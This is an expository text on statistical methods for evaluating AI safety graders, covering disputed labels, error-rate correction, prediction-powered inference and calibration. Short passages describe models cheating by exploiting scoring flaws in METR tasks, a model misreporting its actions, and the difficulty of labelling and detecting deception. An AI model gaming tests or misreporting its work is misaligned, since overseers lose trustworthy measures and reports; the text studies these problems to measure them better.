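Suppose 100 people rate one comment. Twenty accept only "toxic", 40 accept only "not toxic", and 40 accept both. When they have to choose, 10 of those last 40 choose "toxic". The forced-choice vote is then 30 to 70, although 60 people accept "toxic" and 80 accept "not toxic". Testers can combine these ratings in four ways:

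| Method | What it uses | Result for this comment |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Majority of forced choices | Not toxic |
| Soft | Shares of forced choices | 30% toxic, 70% not toxic |
| Hard response set | Labels that at least half of raters accept | Both labels are correct |
| Soft response set | Share of raters who accept each label | 60% for toxic, 80% for not toxic |

A grader that calls the comment toxic is wrong by the first method and right by the third.

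Forced choices can't be converted back into response sets. The vote would also be 30 to 70 if 30 people accepted only "toxic" and 70 accepted only "not toxic". In the notation of Guerdan and colleagues, the forced-choice distribution is

*O* = *Fθ*

where *θ* lists the share of raters with each response set, and *F* gives the probability that a rater with a given set picks each label. Testers observe *O* but know neither *F* nor *θ*, and many combinations of the two give the same *O*. The paper proves that testers can recover *θ* from forced choices only if the task tells raters how to answer when several labels seem right. In a yes-or-no task, testers can do this by adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

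This can affect which grader is chosen because people and language models may have different *F*s. When people find both labels reasonable, they might usually choose "not toxic", while a grader that also finds both reasonable chooses "toxic". That grader will look inaccurate even though it judges the comments as people do. A second grader that misreads some clear cases but labels every borderline comment "not toxic" may get a higher score.

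Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial language models as graders on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factuality and relevance. The graders selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the usual loss may be much smaller. An earlier version of the study compared eight models. On its toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first by response sets but seventh by forced choice. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by forced choice, although it matched people's decisions 30% less well than Mistral Small did. In a milder case from the study's code repository, the best grader, o3-mini, ranked fourth by forced choice.

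These results depend on how often people find both labels reasonable. Where a dataset contains only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues reconstruct the response sets using a parameter for how much indeterminacy the choices hide. In an early draft, the ranking of graders changed with that parameter. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best grader at settings from 0 to 0.2. At 0.3 it matched 55% of human decisions while Mistral Small matched 84%, and at 0.4 the figures were 42% and 100%. A team with only forced-choice data therefore can't tell whether it has a loss, or how large the loss is, without collecting some response sets. The repository suggests that about 100 items with both kinds of rating are enough for a reasonable reconstruction.

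The early draft also used simulations to test how many ratings each item needs. With a "maybe" option or its equivalent, one rating per item was as useful for choosing a grader as three ratings without it. Random rater errors had little effect on which grader was chosen, because every candidate was compared against the same faulty labels. But the errors substantially distorted estimates of how common a label was, so a panel that is good enough for choosing a grader may be too unreliable for estimating a failure rate.

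Automated graders also need the extra option. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that language models do not take a neutral position unless the instructions offer one. But the models became extremely neutral when judging very short answers, so a grader's "maybe" doesn't always mean what a person's would.

Response sets don't settle how to label a comment when some raters accept only "toxic" and others only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues count a comment as toxic if the share of raters who include "toxic" in their sets exceeds a threshold, which whoever uses the grader picks. The moderator of a children's forum might choose 20%, and the moderator of a political debate forum 60%. Both can use the same ratings, and each has to state the chosen threshold openly.

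### Two graders and two definitions of harm

Suppose raters review 1,000 outputs. They agree that 60 are harmful and 850 are safe, and they dispute the other 90. Two graders flag the following numbers:

| | Agreed harmful (60) | Disputed (90) | Agreed safe (850) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A flags | 50 | 45 | 17 |
| Grader B flags | 40 | 80 | 17 |

Which grader is better depends on how the team counts the disputed outputs:

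| | A, disputed count as safe | B, disputed count as safe | A, disputed count as harmful | B, disputed count as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83% | 67% | 63% | 80% |
| False positives | 62 | 97 | 17 | 17 |
| Total errors | 72 | 117 | 72 | 47 |

If disputed outputs count as safe, grader A catches more harm and raises fewer false alarms. If they count as harmful, grader B catches more harm with the same number of false alarms. A team that published only one pair of columns would make a result that depends on the chosen definition look like a fact about the graders. It should report both pairs, along with the three original counts, so that readers who use another definition can calculate their own results.

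Most policies would count some disputed outputs as harmful and others as safe. Suppose a policy counts a random share *q* of them as harmful. On average, A then catches 50 + 45*q* harmful outputs and B catches 40 + 80*q*, so B has higher sensitivity when *q* exceeds 2/7 (about 29%). B still raises more false alarms, and makes fewer total errors only when *q* exceeds 64%. Between those two values, the choice between A and B depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful output than to flag a safe one.

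A policy could also happen to agree or disagree with A on every disputed output. If the only disputed outputs it counted as harmful were the 45 that A flags, A's sensitivity would be 95 out of 105, or 90%. If they were the 45 that A passes, it would be 50 out of 105, or 48%. A's sensitivity can therefore fall anywhere from 48% to 90%, a wider range than the 63% to 83% in the table. For B, the range is 57% to 86%.

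The failure rate is easier to bound. Under any definition that respects the agreed labels, between 60 and 150 of the 1,000 outputs are harmful, so the rate in this sample is between 6% and 15%. If the outputs are a random sample of later traffic, 95% intervals around the two ends extend the range to roughly 4.7% to 17.3%. Reviewing ten times as many outputs would narrow those intervals, but probably not the gap between 6% and 15%.

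Two models can sometimes be compared even when disagreement leaves a wide range for their rates of harmful outputs. Suppose raters agree that 5% of a newer model's outputs are harmful and dispute another 3%, while for an older model they agree on 6% and dispute another 9%. The ranges overlap (5% to 8% and 6% to 15%), but, ignoring sampling error, the newer model does better whether all disputed outputs count as safe (5% against 6%) or all count as harmful (8% against 15%). The older model would do better only under a definition that counted many of the newer model's disputed outputs as harmful and few of its own.

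Teams sometimes avoid the problem by deleting disputed items. In the example, that would leave A with a sensitivity of 83% and B with 67%, each with 17 false positives. A would look at least as good as B on every measure, and the results would not show how the graders differ on the disputed outputs.

Letting a language model decide which items to delete adds a further bias. Tang and Qu had Gemini 3.8 Flash rate the sentences in their English and French pairs, then removed every pair whose intended label the ratings didn't support. The accuracy of ten smaller language models on the remaining pairs rose by 5.6 percentage points, while removing the same number of pairs at random didn't change it. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the tested models scored 18.9 points lower on those Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. The filter was therefore removing valid pairs that the models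 got wrong. The models' ranking barely changed, so the filter mainly distorted their absolute scores.

The same experiment casts doubt on using language models as extra raters for contested labels. When asked to choose the better sentence, three models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the English pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, compared with 47% for one human judge. Most labels in a benchmark are right, so a validator can reach high agreement while missing nearly all the wrong ones. The experiment tested grammar judgments, which differ greatly from safety judgments, and included only 19 rejected pairs. However, the bias towards the tested models appeared again in a Dutch dataset, for which Tang and Qu had fixed the procedure in advance.

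### Counting runs in which the model cheated

Disputes about labels also affect measurements of what models can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR reported three figures for the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, each treating cheating differently, and said the figures were not robust.

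How a team scores cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person ten hours. It completes 40 honestly, fails 30, and passes the other 30 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the team discards those runs. The time horizon would therefore be shorter than ten hours under the first treatment and longer under the other two.

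People can agree about what happened in every run and still disagree about how to score the runs in which the model cheated. Someone deciding whether to give the model real work has good reason to count cheating as failure, since the work would not have been done. The resulting success rate may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly. Counting every cheat as a success gives an upper limit for the estimate. Even discarding the runs assumes that the model would have succeeded on those tasks as often as on the rest, which overestimates its ability if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

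### Estimating accuracy when no label is certain

Latent class methods estimate raters' error rates without a reference standard. They assume that every item has a true label that nobody observes, and fit the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement among raters.

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced a widely used version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. The algorithm starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity against them. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

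Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful, two raters have a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and three careless raters have 60% for both. The two careful raters call an output harmful and the other three call it safe. If their errors are independent, the odds that it is harmful are

(0.10/0.90) × (0.95/0.05)² × (0.40/0.60)³ ≈ 11.9

which is a probability of 92%, even though the majority voted the other way.

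The method is well suited to disagreements caused by raters' mistakes. It can go badly wrong when raters have different values, because it cannot represent two legitimate definitions. If three raters consider insults harmful and two don't, the estimated "true" label will tend to follow the three, and the other two will appear to have poor sensitivity.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate error rates with only two tests if they are applied to two populations with different prevalences. One population isn't enough because it provides fewer independent numbers than there are unknowns. With two graders, each output falls into one of four cells: both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The four shares sum to 1, so a population provides three independent numbers. The five unknowns are two sensitivities, two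 specificities and one prevalence. A second population adds three numbers and only one unknown, its own prevalence. The six numbers can then determine the six unknowns, as long as the graders do better than chance.

This works only under two assumptions. The first, a transport assumption, is that the graders' sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations. A team that used ordinary conversations as one population and deliberate attacks as the other would probably violate it. The second is that the graders' errors are independent once the true label is known. Allowing for correlated errors adds at least two unknowns, one for harmful outputs and one for safe ones, which makes at least eight unknowns to estimate from six numbers. Even without correlated errors, the model needs all six numbers to estimate its six unknowns, so none are left to check either assumption.

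Correlated errors can make the answer wrong while the model fits perfectly. Suppose a quarter of harmful outputs use code words that neither grader understands. Each grader flags 90% of the plain harmful outputs, and 5% of both the safe ones and the coded ones, with no other link between their errors. Since the graders treat coded outputs exactly as they treat safe ones, a latent class model counts them as safe:

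| | Truth | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in the first population | 20% | 15% |
| Prevalence in the second population | 40% | 30% |
| Sensitivity of each grader | 69% | 90% |
| Specificity of each grader | 95% | 95% |

Adding a third population would give the model three more numbers to fit and only one more unknown, but the model would still fit just as well, and its estimates would be just as wrong. Adding a third grader that also couldn't read the code would have the same result. Shared blind spots are a realistic worry, because Kohli found that the errors of nine language models were strongly correlated. Latent class methods are therefore most useful for finding careless raters. A team that uses them to estimate how much harm its graders miss still needs someone who can read the coded outputs.

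### Labelling deception

Some labels remain uncertain however carefully people read the output. A model's false statement is a mistake if the model had the fact wrong, and deception if it represented the fact correctly and was trying to mislead. The transcript may look the same in both cases. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples are currently lacking. They consider several workarounds and judge them valuable but insufficient on their own.

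More raters would not help much here, because they would all lack the same information. They might all agree that a model lied when it was only playing a role that the prompt suggested. Researchers can instead instruct a model to lie, so they know which statements are deliberately false. But a detector that passes this test may have learned to recognise a model following an instruction to lie, which could look different inside the model from deception it starts on its own.

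When people disagree about a label, evaluators can often use a narrower one. For example, GPT-5.4 used a browser as a calculator, and a rater can check the model's account of what it did against the log of its actions without deciding what it believed or intended. Two people who disagree about whether a model can deceive could still agree on that label. The resulting rate measures how often the model misreports its actions. Calling it a rate of deception requires a further argument about intent, and the uncertainty in that argument should be reported separately from the sampling error.

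## Can a measured failure rate be corrected for the grader's errors?

Testers who know how often a grader errs can estimate how many of its flags are false and how many harmful outputs it has missed, then adjust the failure rate with simple arithmetic. But the error rates usually come from older data, and if they are outdated, the corrected failure rate can be badly wrong.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

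The formula for the flagged share in the opening section adds true positives and false positives. Writing prevalence as the true rate and collecting the terms that contain it gives:

flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

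true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the flagged share minus the false positive rate, which is the share the grader would flag if no output were harmful. The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often.

The grader in the opening example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so its *J* is 0.85. When it flags 5.85% of outputs, the estimated failure rate is (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 1%, which matches the true rate.

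With more than two labels, such as harmless, borderline and harmful, testers need a table of how often the grader gives each verdict for each true label. They then solve one equation per label. Machine-learning researchers use the same calculation to correct for label shift. Once testers have the new prevalence, they can reweight old results. If prevalence has fallen from 10% to 1%, each harmful output in the validation data counts as 0.1 and each harmless one as 1.1. With these weights, the old labels give the 15% precision calculated in the opening section.

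### The transport assumption

Suppose the grader's specificity falls to 0.90 on later data, perhaps because a new model writes in a style that the grader misclassifies as harmful. If prevalence is still 1%, the grader flags 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 10.8% of outputs. Testers who still use the old specificity will calculate a failure rate of (0.108 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 6.8%, nearly seven times the true rate.

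The Rogan-Gladen estimator therefore assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new data as on the labelled data, though prevalence can differ. This transport assumption holds under pure label shift but usually fails under covariate shift. Under concept shift, the measured sensitivity and specificity describe agreement with labels that are no longer correct.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that results when the assumption fails. In the terms used here, with *J* calculated from the old figures, it is:

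bias = (true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity) / *J*

When harm is rare, even a small change in specificity has a large effect on the estimate. At a true rate of 1%, each percentage point of lost specificity adds about 1.2 percentage points to the estimate, more than the true rate itself. If sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the estimate drops only from 1% to 0.76%, although it then misses nearly a quarter of the harm.

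Correction can also make an estimate less accurate. In the earlier example based on Eiras and colleagues' error rates, 10% of each model's answers were harmful, but the HarmBench classifier flagged 29% of the older model's answers and only 19% of the newer model's, which were stories. Correcting both figures with the error rates for ordinary answers gives 10% for the older model and −4.5% for the newer one. Testers usually report a negative estimate as zero, but a clearly negative one is a warning that the error rates are out of date.

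### Why a small denominator widens the interval

Dividing by *J* magnifies any error in the numerator. If *J* is 0.85, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of 1.2 points in the estimate. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, *J* is 0.2 and the same error becomes five points.

The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If the grader has labelled *n* new outputs, and people have labelled *m*₁ harmful and *m*₀ harmless outputs to measure its error rates, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately:

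(1/*J*) × √( *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *r*²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *r*)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ )

Here *f* is the flagged share, *r* the true rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Suppose the grader flags 5.85% of 10,000 new outputs, and its error rates were estimated on 100 harmful and 900 harmless outputs. The corrected estimate is 1%, with a standard error of 0.89 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to about 2.7%. Uncertainty about the specificity accounts for nine-tenths of the variance, so running the grader on a million more outputs would barely narrow the interval.

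If people instead labelled a random sample of 1,000 of the new outputs and ignored the grader, the standard error would be 0.31 points. Reusing old labels requires no new labelling, but for rare failures they can be much less informative than the same number of new ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a grader's verdicts with new human labels. Suppose a team has 10,000 new outputs:

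1. People label a random 1,000 of them.
2. The grader labels all 10,000.
3. On the 1,000 outputs with both labels, the team calculates how far the grader's flagged share exceeds the true harmful share.
4. It subtracts that difference from the flagged share of the other 9,000.

The formula is:

estimated rate = *f* − (1/*m*) Σ(*g*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)

Here *f* is the flagged share of the outputs without human labels, *m* is the number of outputs with human labels, *g*ⱼ is 1 if the grader flags output *j*, and *y*ⱼ is 1 if people consider it harmful. In a typical labeled sample of 1,000, the grader whose specificity has fallen to 0.90 flags 108 outputs and people consider 10 of the 1,000 harmful, a difference of 9.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from an *f* of 10.8% gives 1%, even though nobody knew that the specificity had changed. The estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is, as long as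 people label a random sample of the outputs whose failure rate the team wants to know.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, *λ*, which controls how much the grader's verdicts count:

estimated rate = human-labelled rate + *λ* × (flagged share without human labels − flagged share with them)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The team chooses the *λ* that minimises the variance of the estimate, and this *λ* is close to 0 when the grader is poor.

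Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods when all use the same random sample of human labels. They prove that, in large samples, ordinary PPI is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best *λ* is as precise as any standard method can be with such a sample.

The first four rows of the table come from the usual variance formulas, for the grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, when people label 1,000 of 10,000 outputs. The last row is for a stratified sample, in which the team draws about 410 of the 1,000 outputs from the flagged ones.

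| Method | Standard error at a true rate of 10% (points) | Standard error at a true rate of 1% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary PPI | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| PPI++ | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Human labels stratified by the grader's verdict | 0.54 | 0.17 |

At a true failure rate of 10%, PPI++ makes 1,000 labels about as useful as 2,000. At 1%, it adds almost nothing, and both Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI do much worse than ignoring the grader, because most of the grader's flags are false. Using the grader's verdicts to choose which outputs people label helps far more than using them to adjust the result afterwards. Chen and colleagues outline a general version of their estimator that weights each labelled output by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a team can use the verdicts for both purposes.

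The researchers tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 graded three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. The researchers used a random tenth of the votes as human labels and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. In several cases, the 90% interval from the raw grader never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30. Rogan-Gladen intervals had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96, on a scale from 0 to 1.

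The comparison did not include an estimate using only human labels. By the ordinary formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the graders seem to have added nothing. The graders were weak, with an estimated *J* between 0.14 and 0.46. Chen and colleagues' results also assume that the labelled cases come from the same data as the rest, and they leave distribution shift to future work.

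### Reusing labels across models

Rogan-Gladen needs only the grader's sensitivity and specificity, so a team can estimate them from one model's labeled outputs and reuse them for every later model, as long as the transport assumption holds. PPI needs human labels on outputs from each model being measured. With either method, a team that replaces its grader can keep its human labels and run the new grader on the same outputs.

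Fiedler shows that PPI++ cannot avoid this trade-off. Suppose a team has labels for an old model, with true rate *r*_old and flagged share *f*_old, and wants the rate for a new one. The PPI++ formula becomes:

*r*_new = *r*_old + *λ*(*f*_new − *f*_old)

If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, their flagged shares differ by *J* times the difference in their true failure rates. The estimate is therefore unbiased only if *λ* = 1/*J*, which makes the formula identical to Rogan-Gladen. With the example grader, an old model with a true failure rate of 10% has a flagged share of 13.5%. If a new model's flagged share is 5.85%, its estimated failure rate is 10% + (5.85% − 13.5%) / 0.85 = 1%.

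Fiedler tested shared labels on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, by comparing the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader read each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the correct one. On biology, the grader Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

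| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse. PPI++ got the direction right with the same total number of labels, but its interval still did not contain the true figure.

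Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference with its interval. On biology, this check clearly showed that sharing labels between the models was a problem. But a difference in *J* too small to detect can still reverse a close comparison. On mathematics, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, even though the two models were almost equally accurate.

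### A test of whether the correction still holds

A numerical score provides more information than a yes-or-no verdict. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a small labelled sample to learn the average quality for each score, then applies this calibration to unlabelled outputs. On 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers, the method's typical error was 0.004, compared with 0.061 for Rogan-Gladen, and its intervals were nine times narrower.

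However, this kind of calibration depends on prevalence. In the original example, prevalence was 10%, and 67% of flagged outputs and 1.2% of unflagged ones were harmful. If prevalence then falls to 1%, applying the same 67% and 1.2% gives an estimate of 5.0%, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 1%.

Landesberg and Narayan found the same weakness in their own method. They varied the share of comparisons the first answer won in the labelled sample, while leaving it at about 51% in the test data. Their estimate was 0.14 too low when the labelled share was 30% and 0.14 too high when it was 70%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator's average bias stayed below 0.007.

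The experiment is good evidence that Rogan-Gladen works when the class balance changes, but it did not test changes in sensitivity or specificity. The researchers changed the mix of the two classes but not the kinds of pairs within each, so the grader's error rates within each class stayed the same apart from chance variation. The example of the grader whose specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.90 shows how a change in those error rates affects the corrected failure rate.

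Landesberg and Narayan propose a transport test to check for such changes. For each new model, prompt or time period, the team collects about 50 to 200 new labels. It subtracts the calibrated score from each label and tests whether the average difference is zero. If it isn't, the team should recalibrate or decline to report an absolute figure.

They tried this on answers to 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5 scores instead of human labels as the reference standard. A calibration based on Llama 3.3 70B passed for the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, and a larger Llama model. It failed for a version that gave deliberately unhelpful answers, overestimating their quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

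Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because overestimates on one topic can cancel underestimates on another, and rare failures leave few harmful cases to check. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful, and a team labels 200 random outputs to check a grader's sensitivity and specificity directly. About 198 of those outputs will be harmless. The grader will wrongly flag about 10 of them if its specificity is 0.95 and about 20 if it is 0.90, a difference the team would usually detect. But only about two outputs will be harmful, too few to show whether sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.70.

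A team with these labels can also add the average difference to its estimate, as in PPI. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to recalibrate where possible, because this adjustment corrects only the average.

### How many labels a comparison needs

Estimating the grader's error rates separately for each condition avoids the need to share labels between conditions, but it requires many more labels. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026), six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists, and an automatic grader marked whether each answer contained an invented claim. The grader's overall F1 was 0.916. Its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt, though the samples were too small to establish that the true rates differed.

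One comparison was between a neutral request to reconsider and a prompt that confidently insisted the thing existed. On 300 matched cases, the grader found invented claims in 39.7% of answers to the neutral prompt and 51.0% of answers to the confident one, a difference of 11.3 percentage points. Crayton corrected each figure using sensitivity and specificity estimates from 48 labelled answers per prompt. This reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

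For the confident prompt, the grader's specificity was estimated from only 28 answers without invented claims, five of which it wrongly flagged. If it had flagged four, the corrected difference would have been about 5.7 points instead of 3.2. The correction also assumed that error rates from one set of cases applied to another.

Relabelling the matched cases worked better, giving a difference of 7.0 points with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. A third prompt only expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. Relabelling reduced the difference between that prompt and the neutral one from 9.3 points to 2.3, with an interval that included zero. Each comparison required labels for 600 answers, which came from another language model. The study therefore measures how far the grader departed from that model, and human raters might disagree with both.

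### When the grader flags nothing

The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot recover the true failure rate when the grader flags nothing. The numerator becomes specificity − 1, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe such a case in *Catching One in Five*. An automatic quality gate for their company's food-ordering agent passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems.

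Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero reading cannot put any limit on the true rate without independent human data. This is right for their gate, but a zero can be informative if the sensitivity is known. By the rule of three, no flags in 100 conversations implies a flagged share of at most about 3%. The true rate can be no higher than the flagged share divided by the sensitivity, whatever the specificity. With a sensitivity of 90%, the limit is about 3%. With 22%, which is two out of nine, it is 14%. The 95% interval for two out of nine goes down to 6%, which raises the limit to about 48%, and a sensitivity of zero gives no limit at all. (These figures are only illustrative, because the company measured how many recurring problems the gate caught, while the formula needs the share of faulty conversations.)

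The gate's true sensitivity to these defects may have been zero. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the language-model judge's quality scores. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and the gate failed none of them. Connecting the gate to those notes would be a better first step than any statistical correction. The study covers one company's agent on test conversations designed to include difficult cases, so its exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

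### When to correct, relabel or report a range

Correcting with old labels is reasonable when the main change is how common harm is, for example after a provider bans abusive accounts while keeping the same model and grader. The grader's *J* should be high, and the flagged share should be well above the false positive rate. The team should also label a few new harmless outputs to check specificity. It should publish the sensitivity and specificity with their intervals so readers can redo the calculation if either figure changes.

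The team needs new labels for a new model, a new type of attack or a close comparison. To estimate a single failure rate, it can stratify the sample by the grader's verdict and weight the results. To compare two conditions, it should label the same cases under both, as Crayton did. Labelling is also safer when failures are rare, because a small error in specificity can exceed the failure rate itself.

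If nobody can label the new data before a decision, the team can report a range for the true rate. It chooses plausible limits for the sensitivity and specificity and applies the formula at each combination. Zhang and colleagues do this for a hypothetical gate that flags 10% of cases. With a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%. If people dispute the calibration labels, the team can repeat the calculation under each definition of harm.

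Suppose the team believes that the grader that flagged 10.8% of outputs has a specificity between 0.90 and 0.95 and a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.90. Ignoring sampling error, the true rate is then between 1.0% and 8.9%. If the company's limit for release is 10%, the whole range is acceptable and new labels would probably not change the decision. If the limit is 5%, the team needs new labels before it can decide.

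## Do probability scores keep their meaning when the data change?

Many graders give a score between 0 and 1 that people read as the probability of harm. A provider might block every output that scores above 0.95, pass everything below 0.20 and send the rest to human reviewers. This only works if the grader is calibrated on the outputs it scores, meaning that its scores match how often harm occurs. For example, people would judge 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.80 to be harmful. A grader calibrated on one dataset may be badly calibrated on another, even if nobody has changed the grader.

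### Grades of calibration

Statisticians who study clinical prediction models distinguish several levels of calibration. The weakest requires only that the average score equal the prevalence. If 10% of outputs are harmful, a grader that gives every output a score of 0.10 meets this requirement.

A stricter grade also requires the right slope, which shows whether the scores are too extreme. Testers convert each score *s* to log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), and fit a line:

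log-odds of harm = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the score

A calibrated grader has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. If *b* is below 1, the grader is overconfident. For example, if *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, then 75% of outputs scored 0.90 are harmful, and 25% of those scored 0.10 are.

A straight line can still miss errors at particular scores, so a higher grade requires agreement at every score. The highest requires agreement at every score within every group. Suppose that 95% of English outputs with a score of 0.80 are harmful but only 65% of Hindi ones, and that there are equal numbers of each. The score is right on average. If Hindi outputs later make up 90% of those with this score, only 68% will be harmful. (Calibration within groups usually conflicts with equal error rates between them.)

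### Measuring calibration

Suppose a grader gives 1,000 outputs one of two scores:

| Score | Outputs | Judged harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 0.10 | 800 | 40 | 5% |

The average score is 0.24, but only 16% of the outputs are harmful.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. Here it is 0.096, and lower is better. It splits into three parts:

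Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*s*ₖ − *h*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*h*ₖ − *h*)² + *h*(1 − *h*)

Here *n*ₖ is the number of outputs with score *s*ₖ, *h*ₖ is the share of them that are harmful, *n* is the total number of outputs and *h* is the overall prevalence. The first part measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how well the scores separate outputs with different rates of harm. The third depends only on prevalence. In the example, the Brier score is 0.010 − 0.048 + 0.134. Because of the third part, testers can't compare Brier scores between datasets with different prevalences. A grader that always gives the prevalence as its score gets a Brier score of 0.25 when half the outputs are harmful and about 0.01 when 1% are.

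Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the grader gave to the true outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a grader gives a harmless output a 0.99 probability of being harmful, that adds 0.98 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the log loss total. At 0.9999, the figures are 1.00 and 9.2. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models, which are graders built to block harmful prompts or responses, on seven benchmarks. Llama Guard 4 had a somewhat worse Brier score than Llama Guard 3 (0.127 against 0.098), but its log loss was 3.6 times as high.

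The most common measure in this literature is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort outputs into bins by score and, in each bin, find the gap between the average score and the share of outputs that are harmful. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its bin. In the example, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the scores are binned. Suppose half the outputs score 0.72 and 82% of them are harmful, while the other half score 0.78 and 68% of them are harmful. A single bin from 0.70 to 0.80 gives an ECE of zero, because the average score and the overall rate of harm are both 75%. Splitting the bin at 0.75 gives an ECE of 10%.

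Small samples make the ECE too high, because chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested graders on 24 items at a time, sorted into four bins. If a perfectly calibrated grader's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, its ECE in such a test would average about 14%. With 1,000 items in ten bins, it would still average about 3%. Afrin and Shihab therefore rely mainly on the Brier score and log loss. The Brier score can also improve while the ECE gets worse. For *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, one recalibration method improved the Brier score from 0.075 to 0.068 but made the ECE slightly worse.

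### Calibration and ranking

A calibrated grader can still be useless for telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. In the example, a grader that scored every output 0.16 would have an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Its Brier score would be 0.134, worse than the original grader's 0.096.

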